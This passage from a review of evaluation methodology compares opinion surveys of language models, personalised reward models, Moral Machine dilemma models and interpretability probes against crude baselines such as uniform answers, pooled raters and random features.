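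| | Alignment with X | Alignment with Y |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform respondent | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Model | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Model's share of attainable gain over uniform | −67% | 44% |

The model agrees with Group X less than uniformly random answers do, and with Group Y much more. Relative to this baseline, its agreement is therefore higher with Y than with X, which reverses the usual reading that the model reflects the opinions of X.

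The example also shows a limit of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' result. The model is closer to uniform (a distance of 0.40) than to Group Y (0.50), but it predicts Y far better than the uniform respondent does, whose distance from Y is 0.90. So a model that is closer to uniform than to people can still predict people's answers better than uniform answers do. This distinction doesn't matter for base models, because their corrected answers were practically uniform, but it may matter for GPT-4.

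In the Pew data, this explanation predicts which groups Santurkar and colleagues found closest to base models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report that, within their categories, people with low incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics gave answers nearest to uniform, while people over 65 and widowed people gave answers furthest from it. Santurkar and colleagues had suggested that base models share these leanings because they learned from similar pools of internet writers, but the scores can be explained without assuming this.

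The shift towards liberals was probably real, although Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that it could also result from answer-order bias. Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with the options in a random order for each question, and text-davinci-003, the newest OpenAI model they tested, still scored 0.708 with liberals and 0.639 with very conservative people. One random order per question doesn't remove the bias from that question, but over 1,498 questions the bias should favour different opinions about equally often.

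Comparisons between countries have the same problem. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, ranked 66 countries and regions by how well their answers to the World Values Survey matched those of OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model. Mongolia came second, although the model was trained on almost no Mongolian text, because Mongolians' answers were nearly uniform. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) similarly reports that models placed all countries close together near the middle of cultural scales. A country that really is near the middle would then match the models' answers well, regardless of how much they had learned about it.

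### How far wording and format move the results

Details other than answer order also affect a model's answers. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five leading models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They reversed the order of the scale, or asked for the full text of an answer instead of its number. These changes often moved the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

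The models also chose between job applicants' cover letters that expressed different cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking the models for an explanation before the rating significantly changed their preferences on three of six cultural dimensions.

Khan and colleagues' clearest example concerns an earlier finding by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. When Khan and colleagues made GPT-4o choose between lives in two countries on a four-point scale, it also favored some countries over others. When they added a neutral option, it chose that option in every comparison. The forced choices may still reflect a weak preference that appears only when neutrality isn't available. But it would be misleading to report that the model values some lives more than others without adding that it chose the neutral option every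 time it was offered.

Telling models to answer as someone from a particular country did not solve the problem. Their answers were on average 6.14 times as far from people's answers as people in different countries were from one another. Prompts that an algorithm had optimised on real survey answers reduced the ratio to 1.94. Another country's answers would therefore have been a better guide than the model's, which makes them a much stronger baseline than uniform answers. Part of the gap probably comes from comparing a model's single answers with national averages, since one person's answers can also be far from their country's average. Khan and colleagues do not conclude that surveys of models are fundamentally invalid, and accept that the results may be stable in some narrower settings.

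### Newer models against the uniform baseline

In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) tested whether the problem lay in reading opinions from token probabilities. They first told models to simulate a biased coin and gave them the exact probability of heads. The models' token probabilities for heads and tails were badly wrong, but the models could state the correct percentages when asked.

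They then asked models to predict how particular groups answer questions about politics, global issues and books. They measured errors by total variation distance, the share of predicted answers that would have to move to a different option to match the group's actual distribution. A uniform distribution over the options had an error of 0.363. GPT-4's token probabilities did worse, at 0.550, because they put nearly all the weight on one or two options. When GPT-4 stated percentages instead, its error fell to 0.229, and the best model, Claude 3 Opus, reached 0.226.

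Half of these tests gave the model a group's real answers to five similar questions, so part of its lead over uniformly random answers may come from those examples. People doing the same task had an error of 0.250 on the questions about US politics and books, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4. Meister and colleagues consider human performance a weak standard, because people are known to be bad at guessing what their political opponents think.

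*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 datasets of human choices and opinions and tested 45 models on them. Each model's score is the percentage by which it reduces the error of uniformly random answers, so uniform answers score 0 and a perfect match scores 100. The benchmark averages the uniform answers' error over each dataset to keep the score stable when people's own answers are nearly uniform. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Most models scored below 20, and ten scored below 0, meaning they were less accurate than uniform answers.

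A model from 2026 has a clearer lead. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, asked Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate how different groups had answered 59 of Pew's questions about the economy. Its average error was 0.142, compared with 0.271 for uniform answers. The table shows the errors for some of the groups:

| Group | Uniform respondent | Claude Opus 4.6 | Share of gain over uniform |
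|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.235 | 0.174 | 26% |
| Republican | 0.250 | 0.164 | 34% |
| All respondents | 0.251 | 0.130 | 48% |
| Democrat | 0.325 | 0.124 | 62% |
| Very liberal | 0.343 | 0.119 | 65% |

The uniform respondent's answers are closest to those of very conservative people, so random answers to these questions would look economically conservative. Claude beats the uniform respondent for every group. Pew collected the answers in 2019, and Claude may have seen published results during training, but learning a group's opinions that way still counts as knowing them.

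Grief-Albert and colleagues also had three smaller models, but not Claude, play members of each group instead of predicting the group's answers. Each model answered every question 100 times in its own words. The versions trained to follow instructions had average errors between 0.372 and 0.458, much worse than uniform, because they kept giving nearly the same answer. The base versions did about as well as uniform, with errors between 0.248 and 0.274. On the Wasserstein distance, the base versions beat uniform in 20 of 21 comparisons, so their wrong answers tended to be near the right ones.

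Liu and colleagues asked three models about particular groups and found that the answer with the highest stated percentage differed from the answer with the highest token probability on 37% of questions. The top answers from the two methods were about equally close to the public's. Stated percentages scored better mainly because they were spread more widely across the options, as people's answers are. A good score for stated percentages is therefore evidence that a model can describe a group's opinions, but not that it shares them or would express them when asked directly.

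Role-play can still be very inaccurate with much newer models. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6-sol played citizens answering the same policy questions as real respondents. On the seven questions the researchers could compare, the simulated share taking a given side differed from the real share by an average of 31 percentage points, or 33 with the options shuffled. On housing, 98.8% of the simulated citizens put a dedicated supply of homes among their top two choices, compared with 33.7% of the real respondents.

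## Individual preference profiles against the average rater

Opinion surveys compare a model with groups of people. Personalised alignment aims to learn what each individual values, so that a chatbot can give one person short, blunt answers and another long, cautious ones. It can draw on people's stated preferences, demographic details, or ratings of earlier responses.

The crude baseline here is a pooled model, fitted to everyone's choices, that treats each person as the average rater. A personalised model that only matches this baseline may still predict choices well, but its accuracy is not evidence that it has learned how people's values differ.

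### What people said they wanted and what they rated highly

Much of the evidence comes from PRISM, a dataset from late 2023 with 1,500 participants from 75 countries. They first rated how much various qualities of an AI model's responses mattered to them. Most then held several conversations, in each of which up to four chatbots answered the opening message and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100.

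In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) compared the stated priorities with the ratings. They analysed 29,347 responses from 21 language models, rated by 1,396 people. For each of seven qualities in the survey, they devised a rough measure that a program could compute from the text. For safety, for example, they counted cautionary phrases. They also measured five features that the survey hadn't covered, including length and refusal language.

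The table shows how much a response's rating changed when a feature rose by one standard deviation. The estimates compare responses to the same message and control for the other features, the model and the position on the screen.

| Feature | Quality in the survey | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Length | None | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the message | Helpfulness | +3.69 |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | None | −2.14 |
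| Lists and headings | None | +1.93 |
| Coherence | Fluency | +1.58 |
| Cautionary phrases | Safety | +0.05 |

In *PRISM-X*, a follow-up study by Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), the model and screen position alone explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings within conversations. Adding the seven survey-based measures raised this to 22.6%, while adding the five other features instead raised it to 23.1%. Length had the largest effect, even though the chatbots were told to answer in under 50 words.

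This doesn't mean that people care more about length than about safety or facts. Counting cautionary phrases is a poor way to measure safety, and only two of the seven measures were clearly related to people's own ratings of the matching quality. People also rated longer responses as more factual and informative, so length may have affected ratings partly by making answers seem more informative.

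The choice of measure also determined whether people's stated priorities matched their ratings. People who said they cared more about a quality did not, on average, give more weight to the text measure for it. Chen and colleagues replaced the text measures with other participants' opinions of how strong each language model was on each quality. People then gave higher ratings to models that were strong on the qualities they prioritised. This effect disappeared when the researchers matched each priority with the wrong quality, so a general preference for good models can't explain it.

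People who asked for shorter answers in their written comments gave less weight to length in their other conversations. For someone who asked for this in half of their other conversations, the estimated length weight was about 3 points lower, more than half the average weight. The link also held when only comments from earlier conversations were counted. The rules for detecting such requests missed most of them, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

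### Predicting a person's next choice

Chen and colleagues then tested whether personal information helps predict how someone will rank the responses in a new conversation. Their pooled baseline, a linear model, ranked 65.8% of pairs correctly. The table shows how various changes affected its accuracy.

| Change to the pooled baseline | Percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Add requests and comments from the person's other conversations | +0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
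| Add the person's taste for particular language models | +0.13 | −0.04 to 0.30 |
| Add stated priorities, using other people's opinions of the models | +0.02 | −0.11 to 0.17 |
| Add the person's own feature weights | −0.02 | −0.18 to 0.14 |
| Add stated priorities, using the text measures | −0.23 | −0.45 to 0.00 |
| Add demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 | −0.85 to −0.26 |
| Use a stronger pooled model, with no personal information | +1.11 | 0.73 to 1.52 |

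The stronger pooled model combines many small decision trees, so it can learn exceptions that a linear model misses. It improved accuracy more than eight times as much as the best personal information did. Even the gain from comments could be due to chance, because the researchers made 12 comparisons without correcting for multiple testing. Stated priorities did relate to ratings, but too weakly to improve the predictions.

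Personal feature weights did improve predictions of the ratings themselves, but this can happen without any change in pairwise accuracy. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) shows this with the same dataset. One person might rate every response between 70 and 100, while another uses the whole scale. Raj fitted a separate slope and offset for each person to convert a reward model's scores into that person's ratings. The typical error fell from 25.5 points to 23.3, but pairwise accuracy stayed at 68.34%, because stretching or shifting a scale doesn't change which of two responses scores higher. The method had learned how people use a rating scale, which is little evidence of what they value.

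### Why six conversations are too few

Although the gains are small, Chen and colleagues found stable differences between people in how much weight they gave to several features, especially length. Measured in standard deviations of a person's ratings, the weight on length had a mean of 0.23 and a standard deviation of 0.17 across people. If the weights are normally distributed, about 9% of people prefer shorter responses, other things being equal.

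Yet the researchers could hardly tell which people these were. They split each person's conversations into two random halves and estimated the length weight from each half. Across people, the two estimates had a correlation of only 0.02. When they simulated people whose weights did differ by the estimated amount, each with as many conversations as the real participants, the correlation was still only 0.04. We should therefore expect a correlation close to zero from so little data, even when people differ.

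A standard formula, which Raj also uses, shows why. The share of the variation in people's estimated weights that reflects real differences is

τ² / (τ² + V)

where τ² is the variance of people's true weights and V is the variance of the estimation error. In the simulation, this share is the correlation between the two halves, 0.044 before rounding, so V is about 22 times τ². The error is large because people rated fewer than four responses per conversation on average, and these differed in much besides length. The weight a person gave to length also varied as much from one conversation to another as it did between people.

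Doubling the data halves V, so the share rises to about 8% with all six conversations, the median number per person. Reaching 50% would take roughly 65 conversations. A better method might need fewer, because these estimates are probably noisiest for people who saw little variation in length.

The formula also gives the best weights for combining a personal estimate with the average. With a share of 8%, the personal estimate should count for 8% and the average for 92%. A sensible personalised model based on six conversations is therefore almost the same as the pooled model.

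Even knowing each person's length weight exactly would not help much. By the earlier formula relating correlation to accuracy, a model that ranks 65.8% of pairs correctly explains about 23% of the variation in ratings. Adding everyone's true length weight would explain another 3% and raise accuracy to about 67%. Adding the five weights that differed most clearly between people would raise it to about 68%, if the features are uncorrelated. Most people's length weight has the same sign as the average, and, as in Dawes's work, getting the size of a weight wrong lowers accuracy only a little. People may differ more in ways these features don't capture, such as their political opinions.

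### Personalised reward models

Several research groups have built reward models that adapt to each user. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) had a language model read a person's past choices and write a description of that person to help predict later choices. They tested this on parts of PRISM and Chatbot Arena selected to favour personalisation, keeping questions that seemed suited to it and pairs of responses on which AI judges disagreed.

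On the PRISM questions, pooled reward models of three sizes scored between 61.7% and 64.3%, while three earlier personalised methods scored between 54.2% and 58.3%. With the descriptions added, the pooled models scored between 61.5% and 64.0%, a difference well within the margin of error. They had an advantage over the earlier methods because Ryan and colleagues trained the pooled models on the full datasets instead of the selected parts. The descriptions and examples of past choices helped AI judges that had no training on these datasets, by up to 4.4 percentage points on Chatbot Arena, but the judges remained less accurate than the pooled reward models of the same size.

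*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reported a much larger gain. Its method learns a few reward functions that all users share, then mixes them in different proportions for each person. With fewer than four examples per person, its reported accuracy on PRISM was 71.0%, compared with 62.5% for a pooled model. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) reported lower accuracies for the method and noted that, according to the method's developers, a bug in the data preparation had affected the published figures.

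Eldagla and colleagues then ran their own test on Community Alignment, a dataset with about 15,000 participants in five countries. They chose 200 people, who had typically judged 225 pairs each, and split each person's reward into a shared part and a personal part. Removing the personal part changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. Personalisation didn't help even for people who had judged more than 200 pairs, so a lack of data is a less convincing explanation here than for PRISM.

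The method can find personal preferences in some conditions. Eldagla and colleagues created artificial users who often disagreed about the same pair of responses. A single shared reward ranked 52% of these users' pairs correctly, while personal rewards ranked 91% correctly. Real people's preferences may be too weak to detect, or may take a form that the method can't represent.

Movva and colleagues found a gain on Community Alignment by personalising a single feature, whether a response uses paragraphs or lists. Most people preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs, and people differed on this feature almost twice as much as on any other. The researchers started with the weights of a pooled model and adjusted only the weight on this feature for each person. With 16 conversations per person, the AUC on new conversations rose by 1.1%, equivalent to less than one percentage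 point of accuracy.

This method learns only one number about each person, and the average weight has the wrong sign for nearly a fifth of them. These two facts may explain why it succeeded where a more general method did not, although the two studies also used different samples and measures.

### Personalised chatbots judged by their own users

The most direct test is to ask people whether they prefer a chatbot trained on their own ratings. Kirk and colleagues did this with 530 of the original PRISM participants, two years after the first study. Each person talked to four chatbots without knowing which was which:

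- **Generic:** Llama-3.1-8B, without further training.
- **Pooled:** the same model trained on everyone's PRISM ratings.
- **Personalised:** the same model trained on those ratings, with a set of learned numbers representing each user.
- **Prompted:** a generic Llama model given a written description of the user.

| Chatbot | Chosen as best first response | Average rating compared with generic |
|---|---|---|
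| Personalised | 31.8% | +5.78 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | – |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.61 |

Pooled training produced 75% of the personalised chatbot's improvement in ratings. The remaining difference, about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, was statistically significant. The difference in first choices narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple comparisons. The benefit was small, but this is some of the better evidence that personal data can help, because real users judged chatbots trained on their own ratings.

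Length explains part of these results. First responses averaged about 355 characters for the two trained chatbots, 306 for the generic one and 262 for the prompted one. Each additional 100 characters raised the odds of being chosen by 57%. After the researchers controlled for length, the prompted chatbot was no longer significantly less likely to be chosen than the generic one. The personalised chatbot's advantage over the generic one shrank but remained significant, while the pooled chatbot's advantage shrank more.

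People's stated preferences had changed little in the meantime. When Kirk and colleagues showed participants what each had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences.

Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o play each participant, using the person's demographic details and written descriptions of their values and preferences. When GPT-4o held its own conversations with the four chatbots, its favourite matched the real person's in 32.3% of trials. Their reported odds imply that always guessing the personalised chatbot would have been right about a third of the time, so the individual profiles gave no advantage over this crude rule.

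GPT-4o did better when it read the person's actual conversations, correctly naming their favourite chatbot in 40.1% of trials. People's own ratings and rankings of the same chatbots agreed on a favourite 68.8% of the time. If 68.8% is the ceiling, GPT-4o made about a fifth of the possible improvement over always naming the most popular chatbot.

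## Short rules against neural networks on moral dilemmas

People's choices between chatbot responses depend on more than their values; for example, the responses' length and formatting also matter. Researchers have also collected explicitly moral choices, such as whom a car should save in a crash. These dilemmas contain only a few relevant facts, which are already labelled, so a simple rule can use exactly the same information as a neural network without GPT-4 or a doctor rating the features first.

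### The Moral Machine

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) used a website that showed visitors a self-driving car with failed brakes. The car could stay on course or swerve, killing different victims in each case, and visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. The site collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

The dilemmas varied nine factors: species, number of lives, age, sex, fitness, social status, whether pedestrians were crossing legally, whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car had to swerve. People most strongly preferred to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of being saved was 49 percentage points higher for young characters than for old ones. The rule "save the young" would therefore match about 75% of choices in dilemmas that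 set young against old.

The visitors were volunteers, not a representative sample. Still, Awad and colleagues split them by age, education, gender, income, politics and religion, and no split produced two groups with opposite preferences on any factor. The preferences did vary in strength, and the preference for the young was much weaker in a cluster of mostly East Asian and Islamic countries. A sign-correct rule could use the same signs for all these groups, but it could not do so for refusals in the chatbot data.

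### Twenty-two weights against three thousand

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, used the 15.2 million decisions in which an empty car threatened two groups of pedestrians. Their main simple model scores each group as

value of saving a group = sum of its members' values − penalty if the car must swerve − penalty if the group is crossing illegally

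There are 20 types of character, such as girl, doctor and dog, so the model has 22 weights. It uses the same logistic formula as a reward model to turn the difference between the two groups' values into a probability. The neural network received the same facts but could combine them in any way, using more than 3,000 weights. The researchers tested every model except the table lookup on dilemmas kept out of training.

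| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Two penalties only | 63.0% | 0.631 |
| Character values only | 71.9% | 0.779 |
| Character values and penalties (22 weights) | 75.6% | 0.814 |
| With six contrasts added, such as humans against animals | 76.0% | 0.823 |
| With finer contrasts added | 76.4% | 0.825 |
| With two-way combinations added | 76.4% | 0.829 |
| With three-way combinations added | 76.8% | 0.830 |
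| Neural network | 76.8% | 0.833 |
| Table lookup | 80.4% | 0.890 |

The 22-weight model achieves 96% of the network's gain over guessing. The network's 1.2-point lead is small but, with millions of test decisions, very unlikely to be due to chance. On small samples the network did worse than the simple models, much as regression did against equal weights in Dawes's smaller datasets.

The network achieves 25% of the possible gain over the 22-weight model, if the upper limit is a lookup table that predicts the most common answer to each dilemma. The true share is probably higher, because Agrawal and colleagues tested the table on the same decisions they used to build it, which makes the limit too high.

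They fitted all the weights, so their results don't show how well equal weights would do. The obvious equal-weight rule is to count lives, but it produces a tie when both groups are the same size.

### Finding what the simple model missed

In a dataset this large, a model's largest errors, which researchers usually examine to improve it, are often flukes. The 22-weight model's largest error was on a dilemma in which 99.4% of 649 participants let the car kill four people instead of a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11% and 26% made that choice, so something was probably wrong with the data for this one.

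Agrawal and colleagues therefore looked for the dilemmas where the simple model's predictions differed most from the network's. They call this scientific regret minimisation because it counts only errors that a better model could have avoided. The average squared difference between a model and the data includes the noise in the data. Comparing the model with the network replaces that noise with the network's own error, which shrinks as the training data grow.

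The five largest gaps all came from dilemmas in which a human was crossing illegally in front of the car and an animal was crossing legally in the other lane. In one case, the simple model predicted that 64% of people would let the car kill the human. The network predicted 22%, and the real figure was 20%. The simple model went wrong because the penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally together outweighed the difference in value between the human and the animal.

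Giving every human a higher value would correct this error, but it would also make each extra person count for more in dilemmas between groups of people. The researchers instead added a separate term for choosing humans over animals. In the final model, a man and a dog have almost the same individual weight (0.339 and 0.333), while the main term for choosing humans over animals is 1.034.

Errors on old-versus-young dilemmas suggested a similar term for age. The researchers then added all six contrasts that the website's designers had built into the dilemmas. In later rounds, they added terms for doctors and pregnant women, and terms that combined the contrasts with the crossing signal and the car's path. By the end, the simple model matched the network's accuracy and nearly matched its AUC.

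However, it was no longer short, as the published list has about 210 weights, though each has a readable label. The researchers had also used the network to work out where to look. An automatic search through two-way and three-way combinations of the original features produced 181 terms and reached 75.8% accuracy, slightly less than the six contrasts. Those contrasts depend on the full make-up of both groups, so combinations of two or three features can't express them.

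*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, a more recent paper in *Nature*, applied the method with a language model called Centaur in place of the network. The task was to choose between options with several attributes, and the researchers again arrived at a readable model that predicted choices as well as Centaur did.

### A dilemma that no set of weights can fit

The rule "save more lives" matches most people's choices when the numbers of lives differ. When the numbers are equal, a model needs a measure of how much people value each character, which weights can supply. But some patterns remain that no weights on the original features can reproduce.

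Suppose the car is heading towards a boy and can swerve into an old man. In a second dilemma, an adult man stands beside each of them. The difference between the groups' values is now

(boy + man) − (old man + man) = boy − old man

The two men cancel out, so the model must predict the same percentage for both dilemmas, whatever the weights. These are the percentages of Moral Machine participants who saved the boy's side:

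| How the boy's side is crossing | Boy alone | Boy with a man |
|---|---|---|
| Legally | 88% | 88% |
| No signal | 83% | 80% |
| Illegally | 64% | 52% |

Adding the men makes no difference when the boy's side is crossing legally, as the model predicts, but lowers support by 12 points when it is crossing illegally. This is an interaction, because the effect of adding the men depends on the signal. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse a child who breaks the law but not an adult. A separate weight for adults who cross illegally could capture the interaction, but that would be a new feature combining two of the original ones.

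The interaction has no effect on accuracy here. The best single prediction for the bottom row is 60%, which is 4 points too low for one dilemma and 8 points too high for the other. But most people save the boy's side in both, so always predicting that choice is as accurate as using the exact percentages. The error about humans and animals did lower accuracy, because the simple model picked the wrong side and was right about 20% of the time instead of a possible 80%. An interaction affects accuracy only if it changes which option most people choose, which is one reason the network's lead looks so small.

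The researchers repeated the test with new participants, and three of the four differences they had predicted were statistically significant. A table in their supplement shows these differences in the opposite direction from the text, probably because two column labels are swapped. A second experiment confirmed another exception they had found with the network's help. When the alternative was a dog, the share of people who saved the human was 9 to 24 percentage points lower for criminals than for other humans.

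### Are moral judgements stable and linear?

The Moral Machine pools the decisions of millions of people, so it can't easily separate disagreement between people from inconsistency within one person. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) measured that inconsistency directly by showing people pairs of fictional patients and asking which one should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as years of life gained, number of dependents and past crimes. Participants judged 60 pairs per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the pairs appeared in every session.

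In the larger of their two studies, with 52 participants, people gave their usual answer more than 99% of the time when one patient was the obvious choice, but only 86% to 88% of the time on three controversial pairs. A model that assumes fixed preferences can't be much more accurate than that on such pairs, even if it fits the person's usual answers perfectly. People wavered most when a linear model fitted to their choices gave the two patients similar scores.

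Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression to each session. In the larger study, two models of the same person agreed on 82.7% of all possible pairs, compared with 77.7% for models of different people. The gap would probably be larger with equal data, because each between-person model used all of a person's sessions and each within-person model used only one. In the same test, two models of a perfectly consistent artificial decision-maker agreed only 89.3% of the time.

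Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, 2025) tested whether the judgements were linear by fitting several models to each person's choices in these studies. Their own model transforms each feature, for example by treating one and three dependents alike, then adds up the results. The version fitted to real participants also lets one feature change how the others count. They also tested the models on simulated people who used rules such as thresholds.

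| Model | Study One | Study Two | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Random forest | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Cousins and colleagues' model | 90% | 90% | 89% |

For real people, the linear model did at least as well as the neural network. But each person had judged at most 600 pairs, and the Moral Machine network also lost to simple models when it had little data. The simulated people followed nonlinear rules, and logistic regression still came within four points of the best model. Its high accuracy on real people therefore doesn't show that they add up features linearly.

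According to Cousins and colleagues' model, one participant cared about years of life gained only if the patient had no dependents. The model predicted this person's choices with 78% accuracy, compared with 76% for logistic regression, a difference well within the margin of error. Interviews provide better evidence that people use such rules. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), some participants treated dependents as a yes-or-no question. Others counted how many features favoured each patient, which is an equal-weight rule.

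*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) compared more complex models in a larger kidney study. The 404 people analysed, who had each completed at least three sessions, changed their answers to repeated pairs 6% to 20% of the time. Neural networks fitted to each person had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable people than for the most stable. GPT-2, fine-tuned on everyone's choices together, did worse than the individual networks for both stable and unstable people. Pooling people who disagree may explain this result, so it is not clear evidence against language models. The comparison did not include a linear model.

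### Language models and missing baselines

Recent studies of larger models on moral dilemmas also often omit a simple baseline. In *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, Goel, Das and Chopra (2026) trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, on Moral Machine decisions. The model had 104,000 parameters and reached 77.1% accuracy. They report no weighted-sum baseline, but Agrawal and colleagues' weighted sum, with 22 weights, had reached 75.6% on a different part of the data.

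In another experiment, Goel and colleagues extracted a weight for each type of character from the transformer and summed these weights to score real dilemmas. The transformer's choices agreed with this weighted sum 92.1% of the time, compared with 77.7% for always picking the more common answer. A weighted sum can therefore reproduce most of the transformer's decisions, though this doesn't show how well it would predict people's.

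*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) tested 75 versions of language models with 0.27 billion to an estimated 1,000 billion parameters. It measured how far each model's average preferences on the nine factors were from people's. A tenfold increase in size reduced this distance by about 21%. The main analysis compares models with one another and with people, but not with a simple rule or random choices. Random choices would have an average preference of zero on every factor, so their distance from people would be easy to calculate.

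The measure also uses only average effects, which leaves out interactions. A rule built from the nine published human averages could score almost perfectly and still fail to capture how people treat a child who crosses illegally with an adult.

High correlations with human judgements can be misleading for a similar reason. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026), people and models rated the moral character of someone who either disclosed information or stayed silent. Across four conditions, the models' average ratings correlated with people's at 0.90 to 0.95 when the people had first-hand information. With so few conditions, a rule that rates any disclosure above silence might also correlate strongly. The models rated the motives of the person who disclosed as more altruistic and less hostile than people did.

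Small changes in wording are a harder test. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that language models matched people's ratings of 30 moral scenarios, but matched them less well when the researchers altered the meaning by changing a few words. People thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than of wrongfully convicted ones, while the models rated the two about equally. A crude baseline that copied people's rating of the most similarly worded scenario would make the same mistake.

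## Probes against random features and plain text

The comparisons so far have used models' outputs: their choices, scores and survey answers. Probes are classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. A probe that can separate honest statements from deceptive ones, or harmful requests from harmless ones, doesn't necessarily show that the model has learned honesty or harm as a concept, though people often conclude that it does. The same kind of probe might also work on an untrained network, or the wording of the texts might be enough to tell them apart.

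### What random features can predict

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, state a proposition that follows from older work on random features. Suppose a network turns each input x into d random features, f(x). Suppose also that, as d grows, the dot product of two inputs' features approaches a fixed measure of how similar the inputs are, called a kernel. Let z(x) be a property that varies smoothly with the input, in a sense that the kernel defines. Then for any error ε and any probability δ, however small, there is a width beyond which, with probability at least 1 − δ, some set of weights W satisfies

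average of ‖W f(x) − z(x)‖² ≤ ε

A linear probe looks for a weighted sum of a network's features that predicts a property. Each random feature is an arbitrary function of the input, and a weighted sum of enough of them can approximate any smooth function. So when there are enough features, a successful linear probe doesn't show that the network learned anything about the property.

The proposition doesn't establish how many features are enough, or that a probe will find the right weights from a limited number of examples. The smoothness condition is also hard to meet for some properties, such as truth, because adding "not" to a sentence barely changes the text but reverses whether it is true.

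Kutluozen and colleagues ran a simulation to see how many features a linear probe needs in a simple case. They drew pairs of numbers between −1 and 1, turned each pair into 256 cosine waves with random frequencies, and fed these into a small neural network. They then trained a linear probe to recover the pair from the network's activations. With an untrained network, the probe's R² rose to nearly 1 once the network was about 100 units wide. Language models have thousands of activations per layer, but the properties that interest researchers are far more complicated than a pair of numbers.

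Untrained language models can pass such tests too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. They found "significant" responses because they deliberately did not correct for the number of tests. The paper describes a similar exercise with BERT, an early language model, with all its weights randomised. A probe on its activations for 300 sentences from film reviews predicted better than chance whether they were positive. The activations of an untrained network still contain information about which words it received, and words such as "terrible" are a good guide to sentiment. The paper recommends comparing every probe with the same probe on a randomised network. This comparison removed some apparent discoveries and made others substantially smaller.

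### Predicting the activations from the property

Kutluozen and colleagues propose a further test, which runs the prediction backwards. A probe predicts the property from the activations. Reverse prediction asks how much of the activations' variance a linear function of the property can explain:

reverse R² = 1 − (unexplained variance of the activations) / (total variance of the activations)

Suppose a layer has 100 uncorrelated activations with equal variance, and one of them is the property itself. A probe can predict the property perfectly, so the ordinary R² is 1. But the property explains only one of the 100 activations, so the reverse R² is 0.01.

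In the simulation, this measure separated networks that an ordinary probe could not tell apart:

| Network, 1,024 units wide | Predicting the property | Predicting the activations |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | about 1 | about 0.2 |
| Trained | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Trained with a penalty on large weights | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The penalty matters because reading a property from a faint signal in the activations requires large weights. Penalising large weights pushes the network to make the property a major part of its activations. The contrast is probably larger here than elsewhere, because the researchers trained these networks to output the property they were testing for.

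The real models that Kutluozen and colleagues tested process images, not text. The main one, DINOv3, had learned from images without labels. They gave it 20,000 computer-drawn scenes in two visual styles and tried to recover the positions of people and animals from 768 activations. The average R² was 0.88. An untrained copy reached 0.33, or 0.66 after they tuned the probe's settings for that comparison, so random features did not match trained ones at this width.

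The reverse R² was 0.18 for DINOv3 and 0.02 for the untrained copy. Twelve coordinates can't explain all the variance of 768 activations, so the researchers also calculated the highest possible value. For one of the styles, DINOv3 reached 35% of that maximum and the untrained copy 5%. When they trained a probe on one style and tested it on the other, its predictions correlated with the true positions at 0.65 for DINOv3 and 0.23 for the untrained copy. Training clearly added structure beyond what random features provide.

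A low reverse R² is weaker evidence than a high one. In the example with 100 activations, the one that matters might have taken a lot of training to learn. On two other image datasets, the trained model's activations predicted the properties better than the untrained copy's did but had a lower reverse R², partly because the untrained copy's activations varied in only a few directions. Kutluozen and colleagues accept that their measure undervalues properties that take up little of the variance. Honesty might well be such a property in a model that handles thousands of topics.

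### Control tasks

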